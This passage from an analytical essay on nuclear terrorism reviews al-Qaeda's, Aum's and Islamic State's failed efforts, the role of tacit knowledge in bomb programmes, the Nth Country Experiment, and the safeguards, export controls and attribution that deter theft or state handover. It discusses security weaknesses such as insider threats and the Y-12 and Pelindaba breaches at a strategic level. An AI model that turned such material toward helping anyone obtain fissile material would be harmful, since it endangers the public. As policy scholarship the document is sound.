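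Analysts commonly read this history in two ways. Mowatt-Larssen sees a patient effort run by al-Qaeda's most senior leaders, and wrote in 2010 that there was no sign that its aims had changed. In 2003, well after the group lost its Afghan base, a radical Saudi cleric gave bin Laden a religious ruling that permitted using a nuclear bomb against American civilians. Sceptics consider the group's efforts amateurish. In *Nuclear Terrorism: Exaggerating the Threat?* (2006), James W. Moore, an analyst at Canada's defence department, describes buyers who stumbled around the black market and fell for old tricks. He also asks why al-Qaeda, if it was close to a bomb, provoked the United States in September 2001 and so lost the refuge where it was working.

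The swindles support both readings. Al-Qaeda could be cheated only because it was trying to buy, and a competent physicist would have made it harder to cheat. It seems reasonable to accept that its leaders were serious and that their organisation was bad at this. But their incompetence gives little reason for confidence about the future, since a group can replace an ignorant agent much more easily than it can build an enrichment plant. Moore's question about timing is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the bomb was either far off or less important to bin Laden than his admirers and his enemies have assumed. A British defence official interviewed by RAND thought al-Qaeda had too many projects running at once. One of them was an anthrax programme, which Zawahiri supervised himself.

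Al-Qaeda's effort, like Aum's, stopped because it could not get nuclear material. The group had a protected base and possibly hundreds of millions of dollars, but found no one able and willing to sell it what it wanted. RAND lists several possible reasons, including better security in Russia, prices too high for the group, and a market so full of police and frauds that thieves with real material could not find genuine buyers. The published evidence does not show which reason mattered most.

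### Islamic State

Islamic State captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, in 2014 and held it until 2017. It had a population to tax, its own territory, and a university with scientific laboratories, all of which Aum and al-Qaeda had lacked. Mosul also had radioactive sources of the kind hospitals use to treat cancer. The group had shown that it would kill civilians in large numbers.

No substantial nuclear weapon effort by Islamic State has come to light, and it is not known to have used the radioactive sources in Mosul in any attack. It did use chemical weapons, and *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors* (Lucey, 2021) examines why groups such as Islamic State and Aum develop them.

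The simplest explanation is again a lack of fissile material. Mosul had no store of HEU or plutonium for Islamic State to capture, and without one the group's laboratories and tax base were of little use for building a bomb.

Lack of interest would explain the same facts. Islamic State was fighting several armies at once and had ordinary weapons that worked. Its leaders may never have seriously discussed a nuclear bomb, or they may have dropped the idea because they knew they could not get the material. Outsiders would need internal records of what the leaders considered and rejected to know which, and they have mostly seen what the group's enemies captured and chose to publish. Scarcity can't explain the absence of a dirty bomb, though, because the material for one was within reach. That absence suggests that the leaders did not want one, did not know what they had, or feared handling it.

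### How many groups want a nuclear weapon

In the 1970s Brian Michael Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at RAND, argued that terrorists want a lot of people watching and not a lot of people dead. On this view an attack is meant to draw attention to a cause, and beyond a certain point more deaths add little attention and reduce sympathy for the group. The attacks of September 2001 showed that this was not true of every group, though it could still be true of most. The dispute was still going when Jenkins (2016) set out one side of it in *Nuclear Terrorism, the Last 40 Years*, part of a collection that paired him with an opponent, John Lauder.

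In *Four Faces of Nuclear Terrorism*, one of the two books that Moore reviews, Ferguson, Potter and their colleagues considered the motives of different kinds of group. An apocalyptic sect might want a bomb to start the final war, and a nationalist movement might want to own one for prestige without using it. But they noted that most terrorist groups stay with methods that have worked before. They concluded that few had the motive or the means for any form of nuclear terrorism, and that al-Qaeda was probably the only one likely to pursue a nuclear weapon.

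Allison's longer list also includes Chechen separatists, the South-East Asian group Jemaah Islamiyah, and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah. Moore's objection to including Hezbollah is persuasive. It had members in Lebanon's parliament and cabinet, so it had a great deal to lose, and Allison mostly imagined it using a bomb after somebody had attacked or cornered it. Many armed groups are hostile to the United States, but evidence that one has tried to buy uranium is very rare.

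Mowatt-Larssen argues that al-Qaeda's leaders chose a target first and then looked for whatever would destroy it, whether or not it was easy. He therefore rejects the idea that a preference for familiar weapons protects anyone from the group. His best evidence is that Zawahiri called off a planned cyanide attack on the New York subway in favour of "something better". If he is right, the lack of small chemical or radiological attacks by al-Qaeda's leadership is weak evidence about its interest in large ones.

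Even so, the two groups' actions are closer to the sceptics' account. Aum wanted a nuclear war and al-Qaeda wanted a nuclear explosion, but neither waited for the bomb. Aum used sarin, and al-Qaeda used hijacked airliners, which other people had already built and its members could learn to fly. Aum's leaders turned away from the nuclear project partly because it was difficult. This is the effect Hegghammer suspected with insiders, that high barriers also reduce the number of groups that try.

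Past forecasts of WMD terrorism have been poor. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that in the years after Aum's attack, several senior American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. In June 2003 the American government warned that al-Qaeda would very probably attempt such an attack in the next two years. No such attack came. Mowatt-Larssen, who defends taking the threat seriously, accepts that the warning may have been wrong, but thinks the campaign against al-Qaeda may have disrupted whatever was under way. The failed predictions count against the idea that a catastrophe was close, but they are weaker evidence about a rare event that may need only one capable group.

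### What three cases can support

RAND chose to study Aum and al-Qaeda because no other group had shown the same commitment and because there was plenty of public material about them. The second reason means that the best-known cases are the ones that left the most evidence. That evidence came out largely because of other things the groups did. Police dismantled Aum after the subway attack, and soldiers entered al-Qaeda's houses in Kabul because of the attacks on New York and Washington. Had Aum dropped its nuclear plans in 1994 and quietly disbanded, Hayakawa's notebook might never have been found.

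Other groups may have tried, failed early and told nobody. Governments may also have stopped some attempts and kept them secret. Mowatt-Larssen warns that analysts tend to treat an absence of information as an absence of threat. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Robin Frost, a Canadian analyst whom Moore quotes, called it sophistry to argue that a large nuclear black market exists and that the failure to find it proves how cunning the traders are.

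Investigators who searched al-Qaeda's Afghan sites had every reason to find a bomb programme, so their failure to find fissile material there is good evidence that the group had none. The lack of such finds is much weaker evidence about a group that no one has raided.

Three failures are also very few. Suppose that every group that tries has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others. The chance that three in a row fail is then

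(1 − p)³

If each group had a 30% chance of success, all three would still fail about a third of the time. Three failures would be surprising by the usual statistical standard, a probability below one in twenty, only if the chance of success were above about 63%. Islamic State hardly belongs in the count because it is not known to have tried, and with only two cases the threshold rises to about 78%. The failures alone therefore cannot rule out an intolerably high success rate.

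The details of these attempts are more reassuring than the number of groups that tried, because neither Aum Shinrikyo nor al-Qaeda came close to having enough fissile material for a bomb. For the same reason, we can't tell from their failures whether either group could have built a working bomb if it had the material.

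## What weapons programmes and experiments show about know-how

Evidence about how hard it is to build a bomb has to come from governments and weapons laboratories. Some had another country's design, others had money and equipment, and one small team had little except a library. Almost all the governments had to produce their own fissile material, which makes it hard to tell how much of their trouble came from producing the material and how much from building the bomb.

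### The argument that skill can be lost

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made the best-known case that written knowledge is not enough to build nuclear weapons. They argued that tacit knowledge is also crucial, and that it would be lost if design and testing stopped for perhaps two generations and the last designers died without training successors. Textbooks and drawings would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to work out much of the craft again. In that limited sense, people could "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

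The argument was about disarmament, and scholars still use it that way. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) lists the loss of tacit knowledge as one of the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. The same reasoning should apply to terrorist groups. If a government that once had the bomb could not rebuild it from documents alone, a terrorist group should not be able to build one that way either.

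The article, later reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), starts with Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first bombs. Physicists expected its work to be easy. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a friend not to join because he thought it would be obvious how to put a bomb together once there was enough plutonium. The first plan, from late 1942, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of this growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much came from engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

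MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer models left out important physics, and that they considered a prediction pretty good if it came within 25% of the measured size of an explosion. They used their judgement to account for what the models missed. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully, and in the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but couldn't.

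A three-year pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 showed, on a small scale, how this know-how might be lost. Some senior people left, and their younger colleagues increasingly trusted the computer programs. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on weapons, which cast doubt on many already in the arsenal.

Many of the interviewees had a reason to stress the importance of judgement, because they opposed a permanent test ban and designers acquired judgement through testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that neither the few who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their own programs, denied that judgement mattered. A more serious problem is that nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on sophisticated weapons with very narrow margins for error. One source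 told the researchers that much of the physics of simpler weapons is "quite forgiving". The testimony is strong evidence about what it takes to maintain a modern arsenal, which a terrorist group would not be trying to do.

### Copying somebody else's bomb

The spread of nuclear weapons is better evidence, because several programmes started with access to another country's work. Soviet scientists copied a design that the spy Klaus Fuchs had sent them, and Stalin had made the project a top priority, but they still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, at first asked for 70 people and had to explain why he wanted so many, but he eventually needed many times that number.

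Britain had documents and also more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, in many different parts of the laboratory. They wrote a manual from memory that they hoped would spare them most of the work the Americans had done. The British bomb project still took five years. In 1944 officials had planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 staff, but by the start of 1952 it had over 5,000, more than 1,000 of them working on weapons. The British scientists knew what the finished bomb should be like, but they often didn't know how to make its parts.

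China had no spy at Los Alamos, and nobody in its weapons programme had worked there. The Soviet Union trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers, but its weapons designers said so little that the Chinese remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". China took about nine years to test its first bomb.

All these countries had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium first. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can say how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start. The one exception among their cases was Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, founded in 1952, which could draw on the national stock of material and read everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed badly, and one left the tower holding the device still standing. Livermore did not have a successful test until 1955,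 partly because its designers had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos. Their failures are therefore clearer evidence of the risks of an unfamiliar design than of the limits of good instructions.

However, as far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell, the first test by every country after the United States had worked. Countries that had to rediscover the skills did so without a long run of failed explosions. North Korea later became an exception when its first test failed in 2006, but it had a minimally successful test three years later.

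*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis published in the CIA's journal in 2013, concludes that a programme that lacks tacit knowledge will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. This seems right, and experience with biological weapons fits it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Soviet scientists at a new plant in Stepnogorsk did produce an anthrax weapon, but it took them about five years, even with some 400 pages of instructions, a sample of an existing strain and 65 experienced people from other sites.

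The skill a task requires can also fall over time. Dennis's example is the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, a laboratory using it depended on one technician with "golden hands", but now a laboratory can buy a machine and train somebody to operate it. Bomb programmes can also now buy some of the equipment that early programmes had to invent. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore looked closely at Iraq, which had bought as much of this equipment as it could.

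### Money and equipment without a bomb

Later nuclear weapons programmes were slower on average than earlier ones, although they had more published science and more equipment for sale to draw on. This suggests that neither can replace experience. *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, a study by the political scientist Hymans, lists 17 dedicated government efforts to get the bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, South Africa's succeeded in five years, Pakistan's in 18 and North Korea's in 29. Six governments gave up, and the outcome in Iran was still open when Hymans wrote.

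These are small numbers, but the difference is unlikely to be luck. Leave Iran out, and suppose that the starting date had no effect on success. The chance that all six failures would fall among the nine later projects is

84 ÷ 8,008 ≈ 1%

where 84 is the number of ways to choose six projects from the later nine, and 8,008 the number of ways to choose six from all sixteen.

Hymans's explanation is political. Building a bomb takes many scientists and technicians who care about the work and do it meticulously, as they do when their leaders respect their professional standards. In a state with weak institutions, little stops a ruler from interfering in ways that destroy this attitude, and he may never realise that he is wrecking his own project. Hibbs (2013) reviews the book in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* and also expects organisation and management to make the difference between getting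 the bomb and "failing miserably".

Hymans argued against a widespread belief that bombs were becoming easy to make. Two veterans of the American nuclear programme claimed in a history of the subject that any well-industrialised country with the will and the money could build a bomb within three years. In 1982 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that an organisation other than a government might acquire a few nuclear weapons in the 1980s or, failing that, in the 1990s. Graham Allison, citing the novelist Tom Clancy, went further and thought terrorists could make their own fissile material.

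The slowdown is real, but its cause is harder to establish. The early group included the world's leading scientific powers, although China and India, which were poor, also belonged to it. Governments that started later faced the Non-Proliferation Treaty and closer attention from their allies and enemies. Hymans finds each of these explanations useful but insufficient. In *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, an interview with Keck (2012) for The Diplomat, he said that his book also acknowledges international efforts on export controls, safeguards and inspections. His list does not establish how much each factor contributed. It also does not establish which stage of the work caused the delay, because only India had ready access to separated fissile material when it began.

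In *Unclear Physics*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer compares the nuclear weapons programmes of Iraq and Libya, using archives and interviews with scientists and officials from both countries. She traces their nuclear histories back to the 1950s (VCDNP, 2017). Asmussen's review, *Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer*, notes that both programmes were well funded and received help from abroad, some of it from the IAEA. Yet Iraq almost succeeded, while Libya never came close. According to the Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics*, an announcement of one of her talks, she attributes the difference to state capacity, which broadly means a government's ability to plan, staff and supervise what it has decided to do.

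According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Libya started with almost nothing and used its oil money to buy what it needed, whereas Iraq had scientists as well as money. Libya later turned to the Khan network, which promised it a complete system for producing nuclear material, but Libya would still have had to make the system work with few experienced people of its own. The reviewer also thought that the dictators of both countries were ambivalent about the bomb and always put their regimes' ideology first. If so, some of the delay came from a lack of will.

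Inspectors who took apart Iraq's nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War found that its main weakness was a lack of skilled people. Iraq had bought specialised equipment from companies in Germany and at least six other countries, had plenty of computing power and had searched the published literature thoroughly. Its enrichment effort had never reached the necessary scale. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed the reactor that may have been meant to supply plutonium, so some of the delay had nothing to do with skill.

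The Iraqi designers had not settled on a practical design either. They had produced at least five designs. A leading American designer called them primitive, although each was better than the one before. Experts disagreed about how close the Iraqis were to a practical design. One inspector said he would not want to be nearby if the device they were considering fell off his desk. A government that expects its soldiers to store and carry a bomb has to make it safe to handle, but a terrorist group might not bother.

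Neither country ever had enough material of its own and then failed to turn it into a bomb. Their histories are good evidence that money and equipment are not enough for a weapons programme. They are much weaker evidence about a group that has stolen the material and needs to build only one device.

### The Nth Country Experiment

American officials worried about how many more countries might get the bomb, which they called the "Nth country" problem. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore ran an exercise from May 1964 to April 1967 to find out how far talented young physicists with little or no experience of nuclear physics could get towards a bomb using published information.

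Three physicists who had recently finished doctorates took part, two at the start and two at the end. Their goal was a credible design for a weapon that would give a small country some influence abroad. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that published newly declassified records of the project, reports that they could use only open sources and unclassified technical support, including computers, and had to avoid any contact with secret information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that a surprised look would reveal whether the physicists were on the right track.

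The laboratory expected the experiment to last a year. It took three, but the physicists worked part-time and the total effort was about three person-years. They admitted that they could have finished much sooner if they had chosen an easier problem. James Frank, the experienced designer who edited the final report, told one of them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. The laboratory sent two of the physicists around the country to brief officials.

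The experiment is hard to dismiss on the narrow question it set out to answer. A few newcomers reached a credible result despite the secrecy about design, and much more has been published since. They also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work, which the scientists at wartime Los Alamos did not know.

The results of the Nth Country Experiment do not apply equally to any three people with physics degrees, as Frank suggested when asked. The three participants were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and the laboratory had chosen them for their ability to do independent research. They also worked at a weapons laboratory with a good technical library, drew salaries and did not have to hide from the police.

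More importantly, they never built anything, so they never had to deal with slightly misshapen parts, materials that behaved differently from the textbook, or injuries. According to the National Security Archive, the report had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the device. But the British and Soviet projects also began with good drawings, and both still needed years of work by large staffs. Frank himself thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a weapon, but that real understanding was much harder to pass on.

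The physicists also assumed that a state would provide everything else they needed, including laboratories and a factory. Their report put the cost of a typical plant to produce the plutonium at about $60 million, in 1960s money, plus roughly $10 million a year to run it with several hundred employees. The experiment therefore shows that a few very able people can do the theoretical part of the work. It did not measure the chance of building the device, and the three person-years are not an estimate of how long a terrorist group would need.

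### Whether one crude bomb needs less

Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier of Harvard think critics have drawn the wrong lesson from states that failed to build a bomb. In 1998 one critic asked how a small terrorist group could find bomb-building any easier than Iraq had. Bunn and Wier (2006) reply in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* that Iraq spent its billions mainly on producing nuclear material, which terrorists would have to steal or buy instead. States also want weapons that are safe, reliable and light enough for a missile or aircraft, while a terrorist group might accept one unreliable device that could blow up its own members. They conclude that if a highly capable group had enough material, there would be "few grounds for confidence" that it would fail.

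They support this with an estimate by the US Department of Defense that producing the material accounts for 90% of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon. The department pointed out that production also took more than 90% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. A step's share of the budget is a good measure of where a government's money goes, but a poor guide to the chance of failure, because people who lack the skill for a step can fail at it even when it is cheap.

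The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bunn and Wier say that a nuclear attack would be among the hardest things a terrorist group could attempt. MacKenzie and Spinardi write that a low-skill route to a crude weapon cannot "be ruled out". They repeat the warning in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, where they say that people prepared to take short cuts might put a crude device together reasonably quickly.

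Even individual weapons designers have wavered on whether terrorists could build a bomb. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, who had worked at Los Alamos, argued publicly that a group with stolen material could make a crude bomb with ordinary equipment. Edward Teller, Livermore's founder, called the idea of a secret bomb in someone's garage a myth. Taylor later signed a more cautious analysis, which concluded that terrorists could still succeed but would need experts in several quite different fields. It also warned that work described clearly in print was "most unlikely to proceed smoothly" without somebody who had done it before. Robert Selden, one of the Nth Country physicists, thought after 2001 that a terrorist group could do it if its members were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

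Lower standards would certainly help a terrorist group. The states in these histories were starting arsenals, and they tested and measured far more than one explosion requires. Because the material was so expensive, they also had good reason to be thorough in their design work. Some of the relevant skills exist in civilian nuclear power and conventional military industry, so a group could in principle recruit people who had never worked on a bomb.

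But a group with lower standards would also have fewer chances to learn. Practice takes time, space and material to waste. Suppose that a project involves ten separate tasks and that its members have an 80% chance of getting each one right at any attempt. If they get one attempt at each, their chance of completing all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

If they can notice their mistakes and make up to three attempts at each task, it becomes

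(1 − 0.2³)¹⁰ ≈ 92%

The figures are invented, and real tasks are neither independent nor equally hard. Still, people of the same ability can do very badly or very well depending on how often they can repeat the work. Livermore could try again after its two failures because the country had more material. A group with one stolen batch would have to get some of the steps right the first time.

Repetition also makes a project easier to discover. A government can practise inside a fenced site on its own territory, but even then the work may not stay hidden. Mackenzie and Spinardi say that American intelligence could follow South Africa's small secret programme in reasonable detail. A terrorist group would need specialists from more than one field to work together for months, perhaps longer, without being exposed by a defector, an accident or a suspicious neighbour. Al-Qaeda came closest to having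 these conditions in Afghanistan before 2001, but it had no fissile material for a bomb.

South Africa is the most worrying example among states. It took some short cuts and, by Hymans's count, succeeded in five years, but it had an industrial economy and a nuclear industry that had gained skills from cooperation with other countries.

Pakistan suggests the opposite. If the news reports that Dennis cites are right, China gave it blueprints for a bomb and enough HEU for two in 1982. That would be the closest case on record to a buyer who has the material and the instructions and only has to build the bomb. Dennis thinks the gift did very little to speed up the programme, because Pakistani scientists still had to learn how to build a bomb. An American official remarked that having a "cookbook design" did not mean you could bake the cake at the first attempt. The case is weaker than it looks,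 because the gift is unconfirmed and Pakistan, which wanted weapons it could keep and deliver, may have had no reason to rush out a crude one.

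## How treaties, export controls and the threat of retaliation have performed

Guards, inventories, treaties, export licences, border checks and undercover police stand between terrorist groups and the fissile material they need, and any government that helps such a group faces the threat of war. No terrorist group is known to have got past all these barriers, so the most informative cases are those in which other people got past some of them. Armed men broke into a South African nuclear site, an elderly nun broke into an American one, and a Pakistani metallurgist sold enrichment technology to three governments.

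### What a thief would meet

The first obstacles to stealing nuclear material are fences, alarms and guards. An employee of the site could walk past them, which would leave material accounting, the operator's record of how much material there is and where, as the main obstacle. Each state is responsible for its own physical security and accounting, and international law sets few standards for either. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which states began signing in 1980, at first set standards only for civilian material in international transport. A 2005 amendment added civilian material in use, storage and domestic transport, but it did not take effect until 2016. Neither version covers military material, so the convention leaves out about nine-tenths of the world's highly enriched uranium.

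IAEA safeguards work by deterrence, as Acton explains in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. A government that secretly diverts material to weapons risks early exposure, and other governments may then impose sanctions or launch air strikes before it has a weapon. Inspectors compare what the government has declared with what they can measure. Because they check only samples and all measurements contain errors, they can offer statistical confidence but not certainty. They don't guard the site and can't physically stop anybody. The risk of exposure does little to deter a thief, who expects the police to look for him anyway. Safeguards help against theft mainly by giving governments a reason to keep accurate records of their material.

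Safeguards have sometimes failed even against governments. Carl Robichaud, who helps run the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the IAEA discovered in the 1990s that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had a covert weapons programme. Under a basic safeguards agreement, a country declares which sites and materials inspectors should see. The IAEA responded with stricter rules, the Additional Protocol, but they apply only in countries that volunteer for them. Robichaud put the number of those countries at 140.

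A group that wanted equipment rather than material would face export controls, which require a licence before listed goods, software or knowledge leave a country. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries responded with a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. They also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their policies. Its guidelines are voluntary, and they bind companies and smugglers only once members write them into national law.

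Export controls mostly guard against terrorists making their own nuclear material, which is their least promising route to a bomb. The controls help indirectly, by limiting how many countries can make highly enriched uranium and plutonium. That leaves fewer stockpiles to steal from and fewer governments that could give terrorists a bomb.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, deals with terrorists more directly than earlier treaties, which bound only the countries that joined them and mainly concerned what governments did. The resolution binds every UN member under the part of the UN Charter that covers threats to peace. Governments must not help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, must make it a crime for such actors to acquire them, and must control the relevant materials at home and at their borders. Pakistan voted in favour,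 but its ambassador said that the Council's fifteen members could not legislate for the world. The Council deliberately gave the committee that oversees the resolution no power to punish anyone. The committee collects reports, many of which arrived late, and matches governments that need help with governments that offer it.

Smugglers also risk being caught by radiation detectors at borders, though these are better at finding hospital sources and contaminated scrap than HEU, which is only weakly radioactive. Police also pose as buyers, which is how Italy caught the gang that was selling the fuel rod from Kinshasa. Such stings may occasionally tempt someone to steal material by creating a false impression of demand.

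The UN General Assembly adopted the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism in 2005. States that join the convention must make it a crime to possess radioactive material or a nuclear device with intent to kill or cause serious damage, and must prosecute suspects or extradite them.

| Layer | Who has the duty | Effect on terrorists and thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and material accounting | Each state and its site operators | Stop a theft or reveal it |
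| Physical protection convention | States that have joined | Sets standards for guarding civilian material |
| IAEA safeguards | States that have accepted inspection | Little direct effect, though an inspection may reveal a loss |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Members, voluntarily, then companies under national law | Makes production equipment harder to buy |
| Resolution 1540 | All UN members | Obliges states to outlaw and prevent acquisition |
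| Border detection and police stings | Each state | Catch smugglers and sellers |
| 2005 nuclear terrorism convention | States that have joined | Obliges states to prosecute or extradite |

All the international agreements in the table place duties on governments. They apply to smugglers only through national criminal law, so they protect no better than the local police and courts that enforce it.

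Several layers are much stronger than one only if they fail separately. Suppose that a thief has an even chance of getting past each of five layers, and that the outcomes are independent. His chance of beating all five is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

If a corrupt guard can take him past the first three, it becomes

0.5² = 25%

The figures are invented, but insiders have played a part in nearly all documented thefts, and an insider can defeat several layers at once.

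### Pelindaba and Y-12

In November 2007 two groups of armed men attacked Pelindaba, the site near Pretoria where South Africa keeps the HEU from its dismantled weapons. One group got through an electrified fence, reached the emergency control centre and shot an employee. The other exchanged fire with a guard and fled. They took no nuclear material, and the authorities have never publicly established who the men were or what they wanted.

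In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of America's main store of highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on the wall, and guards were slow to respond. Government investigators later found that security cameras had been out of order and that guards had become used to false alarms.

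Neither site came close to losing fissile material. The activists at Y-12 did not try to enter the building, and nobody knows whether the men at Pelindaba wanted HEU. But both groups got through defences that should have stopped them or brought a quick response. Y-12 is the more surprising failure, because the United States spends heavily on nuclear security and had urged other countries to improve theirs. It had paid for cameras at the site but had not ensured that anyone repaired them. Checking the rules that NTI's index measures would not have revealed this fault.

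*Atoms for Terror?* (2013) argues that a country becomes more vulnerable to nuclear and radiological terrorism as its nuclear programme grows, because there are more materials to steal and more targets to attack. The study covers attacks short of a nuclear explosion, for which there are more cases to examine. Its reasoning should also apply to the theft of highly enriched uranium, though a large programme at a few well-run sites may be safer than a small one at a neglected laboratory.

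### The Khan network

The most damaging known failure of export controls began in the 1970s, when A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, stole centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company Urenco. A centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that separates uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. Khan used the designs in Pakistan's weapons programme and built a network of foreign suppliers for the parts. The network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

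Private firms and individuals in countries with export laws did much of the network's business. One Swiss family gave Libya centrifuge data and technical training. A few years before the network was exposed, *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright, 2001) described how such trade survived, with companies exporting important items both legally and illegally while some governments chose to ignore it or had chaotic licensing systems.

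Intelligence agencies did better than licensing offices against the Khan network. According to Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. They had infiltrated the network so thoroughly that they could follow a consignment of parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, which was intercepted in 2003. They let the network operate until it seemed dangerous and then closed it down.

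Montgomery argues that, on balance, Khan's network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Urenco had abandoned the centrifuge design before Khan stole it, the plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they came without the designers' tacit knowledge. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler centrifuge in favour of Khan's and needed six years to complete its design, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simple machines themselves. Khan said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained people and technical know-how. Because the network's customers used the same parts, an order for those parts could reveal a secret programme. Knowledge of the machines later helped saboteurs to damage Iran's enrichment effort, including with the Stuxnet computer virus.

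This is plausible for Libya, where the equipment produced nothing of military value, but it is hard to prove in general. Nobody knows what Iran would have achieved with the same money and years if Khan had never offered it a shortcut. The comparison of six years with two is also rough, because Italy and Sweden are among the countries that developed centrifuges independently, and Pakistan may have been slower for other reasons. North Korea fits the argument least well. It chose the better of the Pakistani designs, was probably making the parts itself by 2009, and now has a larger stockpile as a result. Montgomery answers that North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the network did not speed it up much.

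All known customers of Khan's network were governments. A terrorist group would have had even less use for centrifuges than Libya did, and there is no public evidence that the network sold anyone highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Still, Khan's career suggests that nuclear technology can leave a country without its government deciding to send it. An insider with similar access to stored fissile material would be far more dangerous than one with access to designs and suppliers.

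Governments tightened export controls after the network was exposed, as they had after Iraq's programme was discovered, and the exposure also helped bring about Resolution 1540. They had likewise formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's test. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* argues that policymakers are always reacting to new smuggling methods instead of anticipating them. Reacting late was tolerable when the buyers were governments, because a weapons programme takes years and there are many chances to notice it. There might be only one or two chances to notice a group that had already stolen enough HEU.

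### What would happen to a government that gave a bomb away

Export controls can't stop a government that chooses to hand over a weapon. *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013) makes the fullest case that fear of retaliation would stop such a government. The study's data include more than 18,000 conventional attacks from 1998 to 2008, according to the Wilson Quarterly.

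Leah (2013), who reviewed the study in *Article Review 25*, puts the overall identification rate at 40 to 45%, depending on how one codes doubtful cases. The rate rose from 40% for attacks that killed at most four people to 73% for those that killed more than a hundred. The 97% rate for American and allied territory is based on just 37 attacks that killed ten or more people, of which investigators traced 36.

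Thirty-seven is a small number. If the true rate were only 88%, investigators would still fail at most once in 37 attempts about one time in twenty:

0.88³⁷ + 37 × 0.12 × 0.88³⁶ ≈ 5%

Cautiously read, the evidence therefore suggests that an attacker's chance of staying hidden is probably below about one in eight. Even at one in eight, the attack would be a terrible gamble for a leader who might lose his country. Retaliation does not have to be close to certain to deter an attack, since few leaders who feared it after a direct strike would accept even a 50% chance of it.

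Lieber and Press have no comparable success rate for tracing a group to a government sponsor. In *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), their summary of the work, they argue that a government would entrust a bomb only to a competent group with which it had a long and trusting relationship. That choice would make the sponsor easier to trace. Although it was debatable whether Iran sponsored al-Qaeda, they counted it as a sponsor, which made their case harder to make.

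Keir Lieber and Daryl Press wrote in 2013 that Pakistan was the only state sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough fissile material to make one. Iran has since accumulated enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. After a nuclear terrorist attack, investigators would still have few suspects, but they could no longer identify the supplier just by asking which sponsor had the material.

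Many American officials worry that nuclear forensics, which compares the traces of an explosion with samples of known material, could not reliably identify the source of a bomb. But the Belfer Center policy brief argues that governments usually solve terrorist attacks with intercepted calls, informants, tips from allies and coercion. It adds that officials who publicly complain about weak forensics may lead an enemy to think it could attack anonymously.

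The figures for conventional attacks may not apply to a secret state-sponsored attack. Many terrorist groups want credit for their attacks, and a claim of responsibility makes an attack easy to attribute. A group protecting a government that had given it a nuclear weapon would have good reason to stay silent. A reader asked how far attribution depends on such claims, and the published discussion ended without an answer. But Press had already pointed out that the United States firmly identified al-Qaeda as responsible for the attacks of September 2001 well before the group claimed them. Leah also thinks a nuclear attack would be easier to trace than a conventional one, because conventional arms can come from many places and a nuclear weapon from very few.

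In the 1960s, some people feared that China might have agents smuggle a bomb into the United States. American analysts concluded that China was unlikely to try because the American response would be devastating. China didn't try, but there is no evidence that it would have done so without the threat of retaliation.

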